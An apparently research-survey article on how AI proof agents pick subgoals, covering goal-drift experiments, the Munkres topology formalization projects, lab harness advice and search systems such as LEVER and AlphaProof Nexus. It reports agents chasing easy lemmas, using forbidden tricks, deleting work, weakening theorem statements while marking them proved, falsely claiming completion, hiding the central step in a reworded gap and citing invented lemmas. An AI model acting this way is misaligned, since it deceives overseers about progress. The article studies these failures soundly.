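Suppose proving a side lemma gains an agent 1 point immediately, while drafting the main proof gains nothing immediately but 5 points at the next step. A greedy agent proves the side lemma because it compares only immediate gains, while an agent that looks one step further drafts the main proof. The later gain could be arbitrarily large, so there is no limit to how much a greedy agent can lose. Keeping several plans open doesn't solve this if the agent still ranks them by immediate gain, because enough side lemmas can push the draft off the list. Wang and colleagues prove versions of all three claims.

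But these theorems describe worst cases. Their proofs allow the immediate score to contain no information about later results, then construct a situation in which following it is disastrous. If a model's first impression of the draft already reflected the draft's later use, the model could choose correctly without looking ahead. The theorems don't establish how often this happens with current models, which is the important question.

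The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on questions that require following several links in a graph of facts. One link might lead from a film to its director and the next to the director's birthplace. Every graph contained a route to the answer. Wang and colleagues identified "myopic traps", which are first moves that score well but lead to a bad part of the graph. The model often made these moves when it picked the highest-scoring option at each step, and much less often when it simulated later moves first. When the experimenters forced a correct first move, all the methods performed equally well, so the first choice explained most of the difference.

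That is good evidence for short-sighted choice in this setting. A poor choice matters less in a proof project, because an agent that proves a useless lemma can still go on to the theorem if it has budget left. The earlier household experiment, in which models were inclined to put a mug down before heating it, fits the same explanation, but its general-purpose models had their reasoning switched off. A better test would have a current agent write down what each subgoal would make possible before it chooses. If the agent predicted the consequences correctly and still chose the side lemma, failure to look ahead would not explain its choice.

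### An aim that fades

On a long task, the instruction that names the central result may end up far back in the context window, or compaction may reduce it to a single line. The latest lemma and its error messages are at the end, where they may have more influence on which subgoal the agent chooses next. If so, an agent would tend to work on the central result at first and turn to easier subgoals later, especially after compaction. Repeating the original aim should then make it return to the central result.

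Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested four models on managing a simulated investment fund. In one version, the main goal was to reduce emissions, but the model was instructed to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then sell its high-emission stocks and return to the main goal. All four models drifted further from the main goal when the profit phase was longer. An agent that needs to return to a theorem after spending a day on lemmas is in a similar position.

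In another version, the model received emails and news articles urging it to change its goal. Arike and colleagues measured how far its investments moved away from the assigned goal. For example, if it put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without this pressure and 60% with it, the drift was 0.2. When the goal was profit and the prompt stated it without emphasis, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost entirely to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

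The four models all date from 2024, and the experiments concern a growing record rather than one that a harness has shortened, so the claim that compaction makes agents favour easy subgoals is conjecture. Fading aims also can't explain why agents went for the marked gaps in the replay of the Lean projects, because every run there began with fresh instructions.

Easy work that stays in the context window may also interfere with harder work. Pushkin and Abbe had models solve their puzzle with two pieces of each colour, then solve a larger version in the same response. The models consistently did worse on the larger version than when they started with it. The experiment tested how well models carry out a known strategy, so it doesn't show how agents choose subgoals. But if proving lemmas has the same effect, an agent that proves easy lemmas first could become more likely to fail at the theorem,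 and after failing it might go back to proving lemmas.

### A general dislike of difficulty

Mythos Preview preferred difficult tasks in Anthropic's experiment, which is evidence against the idea that agents choose easy subgoals simply because they prefer easy tasks. Another model had scored each task's difficulty from 0 (a simple lookup) to 10 (research-level work), and more capable models seemed to prefer difficult tasks more strongly. Mythos Preview's ranking of the tasks stayed much the same when the prompt stated that other agents would do whatever it left, which is closer to the situation in a large shared project.

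Anthropic interprets Mythos Preview's preference for difficult tasks as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones. Difficulty correlated strongly with novelty (0.76) and complexity (0.83), so it isn't clear that difficulty itself was the attraction. The model liked inventing languages, but much less when Anthropic reduced the task to making a simple vocabulary list. It once chose designing an art experience over designing a cheap water filter, although it acknowledged that the filter would be more useful.

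If a central theorem needs long, tedious estimates, an agent that prefers novel problems might leave them for a more original side question. To an observer, this would look the same as avoiding the hard part. It would also fit the finding in *AI Revealed Preferences* that more capable models are more likely to choose the short version of a dull task.

Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the agents in the Lean replay, concentrates on the hardest parts of a job even if nobody asks it to (Help Net Security, *Claude Opus 4.6 improves agentic performance and model safety*, 2026). This is a developer's impression, with no supporting figures. It also concerns effort within a task, so it could be true of a model that picks the nearest `sorry` and then works hardest on the difficult part of that proof.

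A model that chooses a hard task may not stay with it. *Section 5*, an unofficial summary of the welfare chapter in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, mentions several cases in which the model gave up on a task, claiming it was too difficult. The summary doesn't give a frequency. If agents do this in proof projects, they may choose hard subgoals quite often but finish mostly easy ones, and a list of completed lemmas wouldn't show the subgoals they abandoned.

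## Steering a single agent with written rules and progress records

When an agent prefers easy subgoals, whatever the cause, the simplest remedy to try is a written instruction about what should come first. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes trying this while an agent formalized a standard textbook, James Munkres's *Topology*, in the proof assistant Megalodon. A team that includes Urban then had agents formalize the same book in Isabelle, as described in *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026). In both projects the agent chose most of its own subgoals, and people revised its instructions when they disliked the results.

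Topology studies properties of spaces that survive stretching and bending. The agents formalized 39 sections of the book, and two of the best-known theorems in those sections come up repeatedly below. If two closed sets in a type of space called normal don't overlap, Urysohn's lemma provides a continuous function that equals 0 on one set and 1 on the other. The Tietze extension theorem extends a continuous function from a closed part of a normal space to the whole space.

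### One prompt, repeated for two weeks

Urban began in November 2025 with short prompts that he typed himself. In the third prompt, he told the agent to worry less about proofs and cover all the book's definitions and main theorems first. This probably left many statements with `admit` in place of a proof, so the agent later had plenty of gaps to choose from.

From 22 December, a script prompted the agent. Every 60 seconds it saved a copy of the agent's terminal, and if the last two copies were identical, it typed in the same prompt, which was to read a file called CLAUDE.md, follow its instructions exactly and work for as long as possible. Urban estimates that the script sent this prompt 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks, or once every 10 to 20 minutes on average, although some runs lasted up to two hours. The agent, by then mostly GPT-5.2, wrote about 130,000 lines in this period for about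 $100 in subscription fees.

The repeated prompt never named a theorem. Urban gave a few special orders, but otherwise he could influence the agent's choice of subgoals only through the instruction file and the records he had it keep.

### Rules against looking for easy work

Urban reports that the agent at first tended to choose easy lemmas, often exercises or examples, over the long and hard theorems. It could also "endlessly jump around searching for something easy", which used up time without finishing anything. Urban gives no counts, but he watched one project for weeks, with the book's main theorems already on the list. His account is therefore more direct evidence of a tendency to choose easy work first than the replay of nine Lean projects, where every run started afresh and nobody measured difficulty.

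He kept rewriting the instruction file and published its 14th version. Four parts of it concern the order of work:

| Remedy | What the agent has to do | Urban's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for major theorems | Finish the well-known theorems of every section as soon as possible, even hard ones, ahead of examples and exercises | Describes the pull towards easy lemmas as an early problem, but doesn't say whether the rule ended it |
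| Partial proofs | Put a temporary `admit` in unfinished branches, keep the rest and return to it later | None |
| Progress file | Write a status line for each of the 39 sections and turn to neglected ones | "Only mixed results" so far |
| Dependency listing | Run a script after each backup and look for the gaps that hold up other theorems | Seems to have helped the model get its bearings |

Keeping partial proofs makes a hard theorem easier to start, because an agent can prove two cases out of four, admit the other two and come back days later without losing any work. Urban made the rule much stricter after the agent went back to an old backup and threw away 9,000 lines, more than a day's work. From then on, the agent had to compare the size of each backup with the previous one and give a written reason for any decrease.

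That safeguard may encourage the agent to keep adding to the file, because it has to explain a deletion but not a needless addition. The instruction to always "produce some more code" also encourages this. In the Lean replay, agents removed far fewer items than people did, even without such a rule.

Some of the instructions are also in tension. The agent may do its tasks in any order, but should focus on the major theorems. It should attend to neglected sections, but shouldn't jump around "like crazy". The agent has to decide each time which instruction applies, even if a person might find the balance sensible.

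Exercises remained a sizeable part of the output. Urban lists 107 theorems with complete proofs of more than 300 lines. The names of 13 seem to mark them as exercises, and their proofs total 6,275 lines. Some may be older than the rule, so the agent didn't necessarily disobey it. The longest of the 13 proofs has 768 lines, so exercises aren't always easy.

*Agent Hunt* (2026), a follow-up in which several agents earned bounties for proving parts of the same book, had a similar problem. One agent wrote 800 lines for an exercise that paid only 10 tokens. Early estimates of effort had been misleading because Munkres prints no proofs for most exercises. The project then changed its instruction file to tell agents to disregard exercises as much as possible, because they matter less than the main text and pay badly.

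### Progress files and dependency listings

The two records in Urban's project have different writers. The agent writes the progress file, where it judges how complete each section is, from stubs to fully proved. Urban wanted the agent to keep all the sections in mind, because neglecting some could force a major reorganization later.

A script writes the dependency listing from the formal text. These invented lines use its format for the theorem about primes from earlier:

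```
prime_divisor:   lines:14, admit:NO,  recadmit:NO,
                 deps(1):[prime:D]
large_factor:    lines:6,  admit:YES, recadmit:YES,
                 deps(2):[prime:D,factorial:D]
larger_prime:    lines:9,  admit:NO,  recadmit:YES,
                 deps(4):[prime:D,factorial:D,prime_divisor:T,large_factor:T]
endless_primes:  lines:5,  admit:NO,  recadmit:YES,
                 deps(2):[prime:D,larger_prime:T]
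```

D stands for a definition and T for a theorem. `admit:YES` means that a theorem's own proof has a gap, and `recadmit:YES` means that there is a gap either in that proof or in something it relies on. The last two theorems have no gaps in their own proofs, but both depend on `large_factor`, so an agent that proves `large_factor` completes all three theorems.

Urban added the script because he suspected that many theorems depended on one unproved fact, the completeness of the real numbers, which says that any nonempty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. He thought it should be provable with the existing library, and the agent proved it in 376 lines. An agent that tends to do easy things first can easily miss a subgoal like this, because it takes a fair amount of work and isn't one of the book's major theorems, even though much of the project depends on it.

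The listing gives only direct dependencies, so the agent has to work out which gap blocks the most theorems. A script could count the theorems each gap blocks and put the worst bottleneck at the top. This might matter quite a lot if, as Gyevnár and DeDeo suspect, visible gaps attract agents however unimportant the gaps are, because a long unsorted list would give the agent more places to find easy work.

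Neither record protects against a weakened theorem. ChatGPT chose 30 major results from the project and assessed them. It praised the "nontrivial induction" behind the theorem that a product of finitely many compact spaces is compact. (Compactness generalizes the property of being closed and bounded for sets of numbers.) But the formal theorem covers a product of only two spaces. The script lists it as fully proved, which is correct for the statement in the file. Urban warns that the assessments may be wrong.

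*Agent Hunt* later turned part of this bookkeeping into a restriction in the proof assistant Megalodon, where `Qed` closes a finished proof. The modified version rejects `Qed` if anything the proof depends on is only partly proved, and the agent has to mark the proof as admitted instead. Unlike an instruction in a text file, this restriction applies even if the agent forgets it.

### Orders to finish a single theorem

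Despite the rule about major theorems, the agent sometimes left one unfinished. By 31 December it had done a good deal of work on Urysohn's lemma but had begun to switch to other things. In a special prompt, Urban told it to return to the lemma, make finishing it the "singular goal for now", and do nothing else until the proof had no admits or axioms.

The order "backfired a bit", because the agent began to try tricks that the instruction file normally forbids. Urban doesn't say which ones. He told the agent to follow the rules but keep working on the lemma, and it finished the proof, about 3,000 lines long, before the end of the year.

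When the agent drifted away from the Tietze theorem a few days later, he put the standard prompt first and the special rule after it. He reports no forbidden tricks this time. The agent finished the main step in about 20 hours, with a proof of more than 10,000 lines, though it made a long detour.

Two theorems are too few to show that the wording made the difference. It seems unlikely that the agent behaved better because it remembered the earlier correction. On 2 January, between the two orders, Urban replaced the overgrown session with a copy from 18 December, which removed the correction from the agent's conversation.

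The focused prompts are better evidence of what caused the delay. The agent had put both theorems aside, and it proved both after Urban told it to keep working on them. This suggests non-selection, where an agent doesn't attempt or continue something it could do, rather than inability, though the agent might have returned to the theorems unprompted. Urban considers such prompts a usable way for an impatient user to override the automatic order of work. But the user has to notice that the agent has dropped a theorem and know that the theorem is worth the interruption.

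### The sorry-first method

The Isabelle project ran for 24 active days between 2 March and 3 April 2026. GPT-5.2 wrote the definitions and theorem statements in the first phase and left many proofs for later. Claude Opus 4.6 took over on 21 March, when 51 `sorry`s remained. Bryant and colleagues used the same kind of script to repeat the prompt, and they excluded exercises from the start.

Their main innovation was a rule about new proofs. Claude had to write the outline first, with `sorry` at every step and no attempt to prove anything yet. For the lemma about large prime factors, the outline might look like this:

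```isabelle
lemma large_factor:
  fixes n p :: nat
  assumes "prime p" and "p dvd fact n + 1"
  shows "n < p"
proof (rule ccontr)
  assume small: "¬ n < p"
  have h1: "p dvd fact n" sorry
  have h2: "p dvd 1" sorry
  show False sorry
qed
```

Here `fact n` is n! and `dvd` means "divides". If p were not larger than n, it would be one of the factors of n!, so it would divide n!. It also divides n! + 1, so it would have to divide 1, which no prime does.

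Claude then had Isabelle check that the outline was well formed. Claude also marked every `sorry` for sledgehammer, a tool that passes a step to several automatic provers and turns what they find into an Isabelle proof. One run collected suggestions for all the steps, and Claude replaced each `sorry` with the fastest proof suggested for it. If sledgehammer failed on a step, Claude split that step into smaller ones and repeated the process.

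Bryant and colleagues introduced this to save time, because both models kept inserting Isabelle's general proof commands, which can search for minutes without result. The method probably also changes which steps the agent works on. A single run removes most of the routine steps with little effort and leaves the ones the automatic provers couldn't do, so an agent that then goes to the nearest `sorry` is likely to land on a hard one.

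This applies only inside a proof that the agent has already outlined. The agent still chooses which theorem to outline next, so it can use the sorry-first method on every theorem and still do the easy ones first. Most of the earlier chapters also predate the method, and the strict version of the rule dates from 24 March, three days after Claude started.

### Four complaints about easy goals

Bryant and colleagues analysed the log of Claude's phase of the work. The script sent 635 of the 764 user messages, and a person wrote the other 129. They count 59 of the manual messages as corrections and give themes for only 22 of them. Nine were about proof commands that ran out of control, six about inefficient use of tools, three about memory and four about cherry-picking easy goals. In one of those four, the person wrote "please stop jumping around looking for low hanging fruit".

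There were four complaints about easy goals across the 626 automated sessions in the log. The sessions averaged 24.5 minutes, or roughly 256 hours in total, so a person complained about once every 64 hours. The behaviour could have been much more common, because the supervisor wasn't always watching and one complaint may have followed a whole night of easy lemmas. It could also have been rarer, since a supervisor can mistake sensible preparation for avoidance.

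The share of automatic messages, 83%, is an equally poor measure of how much the agent decided for itself, because a single manual message can redirect the next two days of work. Seventy of the manual messages weren't corrections. People sometimes used such messages to direct Claude to particular work, so they chose some of the subgoals, but the published analysis doesn't include a count of those subgoals.

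By 3 April, all 806 results had complete proofs. Of these, 195 correspond to numbered results in the book, some of which were split into parts, and 611 are helper lemmas, so a raw count of finished items would mostly measure helper lemmas. Claude also proved the hard theorems. The Nagata–Smirnov theorem, which characterizes the spaces in which one can measure distance, took 38 helper lemmas and 22 hours of work over two days. Any preference Claude had for easy goals didn't stop it from finishing the project. This fits the earlier calculation, in which order matters little if the agent keeps going until everything is proved.

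Some of the hardest results came last, including a curve that fills a whole square and theorems about dimension. One would expect this order from an agent that does easy work first, but it is also roughly the order of the book, where these results come late in the 39 sections. But Claude completed one of the project's most demanding results before the end. On 25 March it finished the theorem that some continuous functions have no slope at any point, which is in the book's second-last section.

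A theorem described as "fully proved" may also be weaker than the one Munkres stated. Human reviewers studied a version from 31 March, three chapters of it in detail, and found several weaker statements. The theorem on products of finitely many compact spaces covered only products of two, as in the Megalodon project. A result labelled Lemma 23.1 only unfolded a definition, while the book's lemma goes beyond the definition. The reviewers found no proved theorem that was false.

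Neither project had a control run, so nobody knows what the agents would have chosen without the rules. The second project finished with no gaps, while many remained in the first, but the second also had a richer library, sledgehammer, a different model for part of the work, and no exercises. Bryant and colleagues credit sledgehammer with most of the reduction in gaps. A control would not have been very expensive for them, since Claude's phase cost about $160 by subscription, though about $8,900 at list prices. Someone could copy the project at one point, delete the priority rules from half of the copies, and compare how long each copy takes to prove the same short list of major theorems.

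### Laboratories' advice on long runs

Engineers at AI companies have arrived at similar methods, mostly for writing software. AI Engineer (2026) describes a pattern that Anthropic published in November 2025. A first agent turns the request into a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its tests, and sets up a progress file. A coding agent then builds one feature at a time. Because only listed features have flags, the agent can't count easy work outside the list as progress, though it can still start with the easiest feature on the list.

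Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, advises that the progress file should also record failed approaches and why they failed, so that later sessions don't repeat them. In a proof project, such a record would also help a supervisor tell a theorem that the agent can't prove from one it never tried. He had Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. The target was to match an established program to within 0.1%. Over a few days, Claude got the error below 1% in the main outputs, but the match wasn't acceptable in every regime. For a while, Claude had been testing the program at only one setting of the physical parameters, which limited how much the written target could help.

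Mishra-Sharma also describes "agentic laziness", in which an agent finds an excuse to stop before a long task is complete. One remedy is a loop that sends the agent back to work until it declares the task done or reaches a limit, such as 20 rounds. *ralph wiggum is bad and anthropic should fix it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes Claude's objection that the agent can get out only by claiming completion, and might have to do so falsely. With Anthropic's newer `/goal` command, a model checks after each turn whether the stopping condition holds. The loop also ends if that model judges the condition impossible, so a stuck agent has less reason to report a false success.

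These loops control when an agent stops, but not the order in which it works. An agent that must continue until no `sorry` remains can still leave the central theorem until last. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* addresses the order of work more directly. It advises users to set one objective and one stopping condition, and to avoid loose lists of unrelated work. If the agent's status reports become vague, it recommends naming the next important checkpoint and the command that shows it has been reached, instead of adding more one-off instructions. Urban's instruction about the Tietze theorem did much the same, but it was added to a long list of rules.

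In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, GPT-5.3-Codex worked for about 25 hours on a design program, guided by four files: a specification, a plan with checks for each milestone, working instructions and a status log. If a check failed, the agent had to fix the fault before moving on. This rule stops the agent from leaving a hard milestone for an easier one, whereas Urban let his agent admit a difficult step (accept it without proof) and return to it later. The strict rule suits software, where later parts may not run until the fault is fixed. In a proof assistant, it would delay work that could safely continue without the missing proof. OpenAI credits the files with preventing drift, but its evidence is a single run with no comparison.

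An engineer at Anthropic tested parts of a harness by removing them one at a time. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent had built an application in short stages of one feature each. Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours without the stages. When the engineer removed the agent that wrote the plan, the builder attempted less. Even with a plan, the builder sometimes left features as stubs, such as a record button that did not record, and a separate checking agent had to find them. The application also changed between the main runs, so the comparison is rough, but neither topology project tested its rules even this thoroughly.

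A rule may stay in use after newer models have lost the weakness it was written to correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, so Anthropic's harness cleared the context to prevent this. Opus 4.5 had largely stopped doing this, which made that part of the harness unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes that developers should keep questioning such assumptions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still lists early stopping as a topic for a small recent model, Claude Haiku 5.5. For the larger Claude Opus 5, its topics include task scope and excessive checking. Urban's rules date from GPT-5.2, and anyone who copies them for a current model should first see what that model chooses without them.

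## Choosing subgoals by search programs and by training

An agent that works from written rules still picks its own next subgoal, and it may forget the rules or apply them badly. Some theorem provers leave the choice to a search program instead. The program keeps a record of every open subgoal, uses a formula to choose among them, and passes its choices to a language model, which only has to prove them or split them further. Developers can also train the model on practice theorems that should prepare it for ones it can't yet prove.

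### Plans and subgoals in one graph

An agent needs only one proof of a theorem, but it must prove every lemma used in that proof. An AND/OR graph represents this with OR nodes for goals, which are solved if any one plan succeeds, and AND nodes for plans, which succeed only if every subgoal is solved.

The graph below has five goals and two plans for proving that some prime is larger than n. The effort values are invented. Fermat numbers have the form 2^(2^k) + 1, and the first four are 3, 5, 17 and 257.

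```
T  some prime is larger than n
|
+-- Fermat plan (needs all three)
|     L   every number above 1 has a prime divisor      $0.10
|     F1  no two Fermat numbers share a prime factor    $0.38
|     F2  n + 1 different primes include one above n    $0.12
|
+-- Euclid plan (needs both)
      L   the same lemma as above                       $0.10
      E   a prime that divides n! + 1 exceeds n         $0.05
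```

Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, built a Lean prover around such a graph. It works out the cost V of finishing each node from the bottom up:

```
V(plan) = V(subgoal 1) + V(subgoal 2) + ...
V(goal) = the smallest value of  c + V(plan)  among its plans
```

Here c is the cost of obtaining the plan. A false goal has infinite cost. When choosing its next step, LEVER counts only future spending, so a proved goal costs nothing and c is zero for plans it already has. In the example, the Fermat plan would cost $0.60 to finish and the Euclid plan $0.15.

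### How LEVER picks the next goal

LEVER first has a model write an informal proof of the whole theorem. It then repeatedly selects goals, expands them and updates its prices.

To expand a goal, an agent writes a Lean proof that may leave large lemmas unproved. Lean checks that the goal follows from those lemmas, and each unproved lemma becomes a subgoal. Asking the agent again may produce a different plan that takes less work, so LEVER can always request a new plan, even for a goal that already has one.

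The price of an unproved goal comes from a language model, which reads the statement and picks one of seven bands, from under $0.016 to over $0.512. LEVER then corrects the price as it learns what plans for that goal really cost:

```
estimate = exp( (n·log V0 + log v1 + ... + log vk) / (n + k) )
```

V0 is the model's prediction, v1 to vk are the costs of the plans so far, and the prediction counts as much as n plans. If n = 1, a prediction of $0.10 and one plan that cost $0.40 give an estimate of $0.20. Jain and colleagues set n to σ²/ρ², where σ measures how much plans for the same goal vary in cost and ρ measures how wrong the predictions tend to be.

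LEVER does not separately estimate a plan's chance of success. After a failed attempt, it multiplies its price estimate by 1.85, the typical spread between plans for one goal, and it gives a goal that looks false an infinite price. LEVER could therefore prefer a cheap plan that is likely to fail. By the c/p rule for alternative routes, a plan that costs $0.30 and works 30% of the time is worse than one that costs $0.40 and works 90% of the time, but LEVER would choose the $0.30 plan unless its prices already reflected the risk.

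To select goals, the program starts at the theorem and picks the plan with the lowest estimated effort for each goal. It then does the same for every subgoal in that plan, continuing until it reaches goals that have no plan yet. It asks for a new plan only if the current one would take more than 1.85 times the estimated effort of a new one. Without this margin, small errors in the estimates would make it drop good plans.

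Suppose LEVER prices T at $0.30 and the agent first proposes the Fermat plan. Its price of $0.60 exceeds the limit of 1.85 × $0.30, or about $0.56, so LEVER requests another plan before trying any subgoals. The agent then proposes the Euclid plan, at $0.15. LEVER accepts it and sends L and E to separate agents at the same time.

One agent proves L. But suppose the plan states E too strongly, claiming that the prime exceeds n + 1. This is false for n = 2, because 2! + 1 = 3, whose only prime factor is 3. The second agent reports that E is false, which rules out the Euclid plan. The Fermat plan now needs only F1 and F2, which LEVER selects because their cost of $0.50 is below the limit. A mathematician would correct E, but the formula compares only existing plans with the average cost of a new one.

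LEVER can expand up to 25 goals at once, so it usually doesn't rank the subgoals within a plan. This saves time, but it can waste work that testing the riskiest subgoal first would avoid.

### Shared and false subgoals

LEVER treats two lemmas as the same goal if their Lean files match, apart from comments that describe the plan, and it proves a shared lemma once. Finding the proof that takes the least work becomes NP-hard when each shared lemma counts only once. LEVER avoids this problem by assigning the lemma's work to one owner, the goal whose plan introduced it. Any plan for the owner that uses the lemma includes this work in its total, as both plans for T do with L. Plans for other goals leave it out. The totals can be wrong when LEVER switches the owner to a plan that doesn't need the lemma, because the lemma's work is then no longer counted, even if another goal still relies on it.

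An agent that thinks a subgoal is false gives its reason in ordinary language. LEVER doesn't require a formal disproof, because attempting one can turn into a long search. It drops the subgoal and includes the reason in later requests for a plan. A mistaken report can therefore rule out a true lemma and make a good plan unavailable, but it can't produce a false theorem, because Lean checks the finished proof. This is better than letting an agent keep trying to prove something false, as happened in the logic textbook project.

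### How much the choosing contributes

Jain and colleagues tested LEVER on 80 problems from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems in Lean. They compared it with an open-source agent from NearAI that works on the whole proof in a single conversation and was first on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a limit of $3 per problem.

| | NearAI agent | LEVER |
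|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 80.0% | 96.3% |
| Average cost, with failures charged at $3 | $1.44 | $0.95 |
| Text read per problem, in tokens | 42.0 million | 17.9 million |
| Text written per problem, in tokens | 0.36 million | 0.62 million |

The costs are calculated as if both systems got the same discount for rereading text. With the discounts they actually got, the saving falls from 34% to 16%. The problems also came from those the NearAI agent had spent the most on in an earlier run, excluding the 50 most expensive. This probably favours LEVER a little, since some of them may be expensive only for that agent.

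It isn't clear that much of the saving comes from the selection rule. Jain and colleagues attribute it to context, because the NearAI agent rereads the whole conversation at every turn, while LEVER gives each subgoal its own conversation. They also say that LEVER rarely rejects a plan on price alone. In one case where it did, it priced the theorem at $0.72 and the first plan's three subgoals at $1.54, so it asked for another plan. The new plan's two subgoals came to $0.91, and the whole run cost $1.75. Nobody knows what the rejected plan would actually have cost. To measure the selection rule's effect, someone would need to run LEVER with plans picked at random, or depth-first, and keep everything else the same, a test that Jain and colleagues don't report.

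The model's difficulty estimates are rough. On 64 test goals, it picked the right band 34% of the time and was within one band 75% of the time. Its predictions were too low by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Even if the errors were unbiased, a program that always takes the plan with the lowest estimated difficulty would tend to take plans whose difficulty the model has underestimated. A plan that hides the hard part of a proof in one simple-looking lemma could easily be one of them.

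Another LEVER objective was to find proofs that cite few library results from outside the theorem's own subject. An early version counted each open goal as needing zero such citations, so every untried plan looked better than the current one. The program kept requesting new plans, and its graphs became huge. Replacing the zero with a modest constant fixed this. An agent that drops each plan at its first hard step has the same fault, but in LEVER the cause was easy to find.

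The final version of this objective also allows a rare comparison between a search program and a written instruction. On 20 problems, LEVER reduced outside citations by 42% relative to the NearAI agent's original proofs. When the NearAI agent was instructed in its prompt to reduce them, its proofs had 11% more than the originals. Jain and colleagues suspect that the agent lost track of the instruction during its long conversation. Although the experiment concerns proof style rather than the order of work, Urban had a similar failure with some of his rules.

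### When to split and where to start

LEVER requires a direct proof, without splitting, of any goal it prices below $0.128, because the model tended to split even simple problems into too many pieces. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a system that generates training examples for a Lean prover with 560 billion parameters. The system first tries several complete proofs. If these fail, it tries to repair the most promising one using Lean's error messages. If that also fails, it writes a sketch, a proof of the theorem from helper lemmas that each end in `sorry`, and tries to prove the lemmas.

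A failed attempt is better evidence of difficulty than a guess from the statement, but the attempt takes compute. The extra compute matters little on short competition problems, where the finished model solved 97.1% of MiniF2F with 72 attempts per problem. It solved 41.5% of PutnamBench with at most 220 attempts per problem. The PutnamBench result isn't comparable with LEVER's, which comes from a different model on a selected part of the benchmark.

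A program that can't work on every subgoal of a plan at once has to choose where to start. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for olympiad problems, starts with the subgoal that looks hardest because, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the longest branch determines when the whole proof is finished. The rule for projects that need every subgoal often gives the same order, because the hardest subgoal is the most likely to make the plan fail. The two rules can give different orders when a hard subgoal takes very long and a quick one might also fail.

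### AlphaProof Nexus and the rating of proof sketches

LEVER compares plans by price. For an open problem, a price would be close to meaningless, and a proof assistant can report only whether a proof is complete, not whether an incomplete one is promising. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, had language models rate incomplete proofs against each other. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, dates from May 2026 and comes in four versions:

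| Agent | How it works |
|---|---|
| A, basic | Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately, each editing its own sketch with feedback from Lean |
| B | As A, but each copy can ask AlphaProof to prove or disprove a subgoal |
| C | As A, but the copies share a store of rated sketches |
| D, full | Combines the additions in B and C |

In agents C and D, a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, repeatedly ranks seven sketches. A statistical model turns the rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. A lead of 400 points means that a sketch should rank above its rival about ten times in eleven. The program then chooses which sketch a copy should work on next. It considers only the 64 with the highest ratings and picks the one with the highest score:

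```
score = q + 0.2 · √N / (v + 1)
```

Here q is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is the number of times the program has chosen it, and N is the total number of choices so far among all 64 sketches. After 100 choices, a sketch rated 0.9 that has been chosen 19 times scores 1.0. A sketch rated 0.4 that has been chosen once scores 1.4, so the program chooses it next. After it has been chosen twice more, its score falls to about 0.9, and the program chooses the higher-rated sketch again.

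Agent D also saves the result for every subgoal that AlphaProof has proved or disproved, and reuses it when the same subgoal appears in another sketch. Unlike LEVER's reports of false lemmas, these disproofs are formal, so Agent D can't rule out a true subgoal by mistake.

The search program chooses the sketch, but Gemini determines how to change it. On Erdős problem 125, AlphaProof proved every subgoal except the central lemma. Gemini assessed that lemma as too large and split it into smaller ones, all of which AlphaProof then proved.

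Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on 353 open Erdős problems, with a limit of 3,000 working sessions on each. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of them had been open for 56 years.

The failures are more relevant to how agents choose subgoals. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches for a sample of unsolved problems. Often the agent had proved everything except the central difficulty, which it left as a single `sorry` in a helper lemma that only slightly reworded the target theorem. Telling the agent not to do this didn't stop it. Some sketches also relied on invented lemmas that the agent called known results.

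The raters were told to treat an unproved core idea as a serious fault, yet the sketches they rated highest had this fault. The raters may have been fooled, or every other sketch may have been worse. An agent that can't prove the central step has to leave it open somewhere, so inability could also explain the pattern. Even so, a search that keeps returning to such sketches can use up its whole budget on presentation. It might help to check whether AlphaProof can quickly prove that the helper lemma is equivalent to the target. If it can, the sketch has made no progress.

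### What stronger models do to selection machinery

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran all four agents on the nine solved problems, and the basic agent solved all nine. Agent D was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest, problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Smaller Gemini models in the basic loop and AlphaProof on its own solved none. The strength of the model therefore mattered more than the system built around it.

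The comparison covers only problems that agent D had already solved, and it found no theorems that only the full agent can reach. Nobody ran the basic agent on the other 344 problems, so the comparison can't show whether there are theorems that only the basic agent can reach.

Results on PutnamBench suggest the same conclusion. The NearAI agent solved fewer problems than LEVER under the $3 limit, but according to Jain and colleagues, it had solved all 672 problems in an earlier run with far more time, including one that took five and a half days. OpenAI says that nearly all of its October papers came from a single prompt to a single agent, which would also support this conclusion if outsiders could confirm it.

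So for a single theorem, selection machinery seems to affect the cost of a proof more than whether the system can find one. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect the advantage of their full agent to shrink as models improve. That seems likely for the part that identifies promising ideas, since a stronger model can do this itself. Separate contexts and a shared record of proved and false lemmas may stay useful for longer, because they save work even when the model chooses ideas well. Cost matters more when there are many theorems to prove, since a tenfold increase in price per theorem would be tolerable for one famous conjecture but too expensive for a whole textbook.

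These programs also keep an agent working toward the target theorem, an advantage the benchmarks don't measure. Every subgoal in the graph belongs to some plan for proving that theorem, so the agent can't switch to an exercise in another chapter. This works only because a person has named the target.

### Practice theorems that drift from their target

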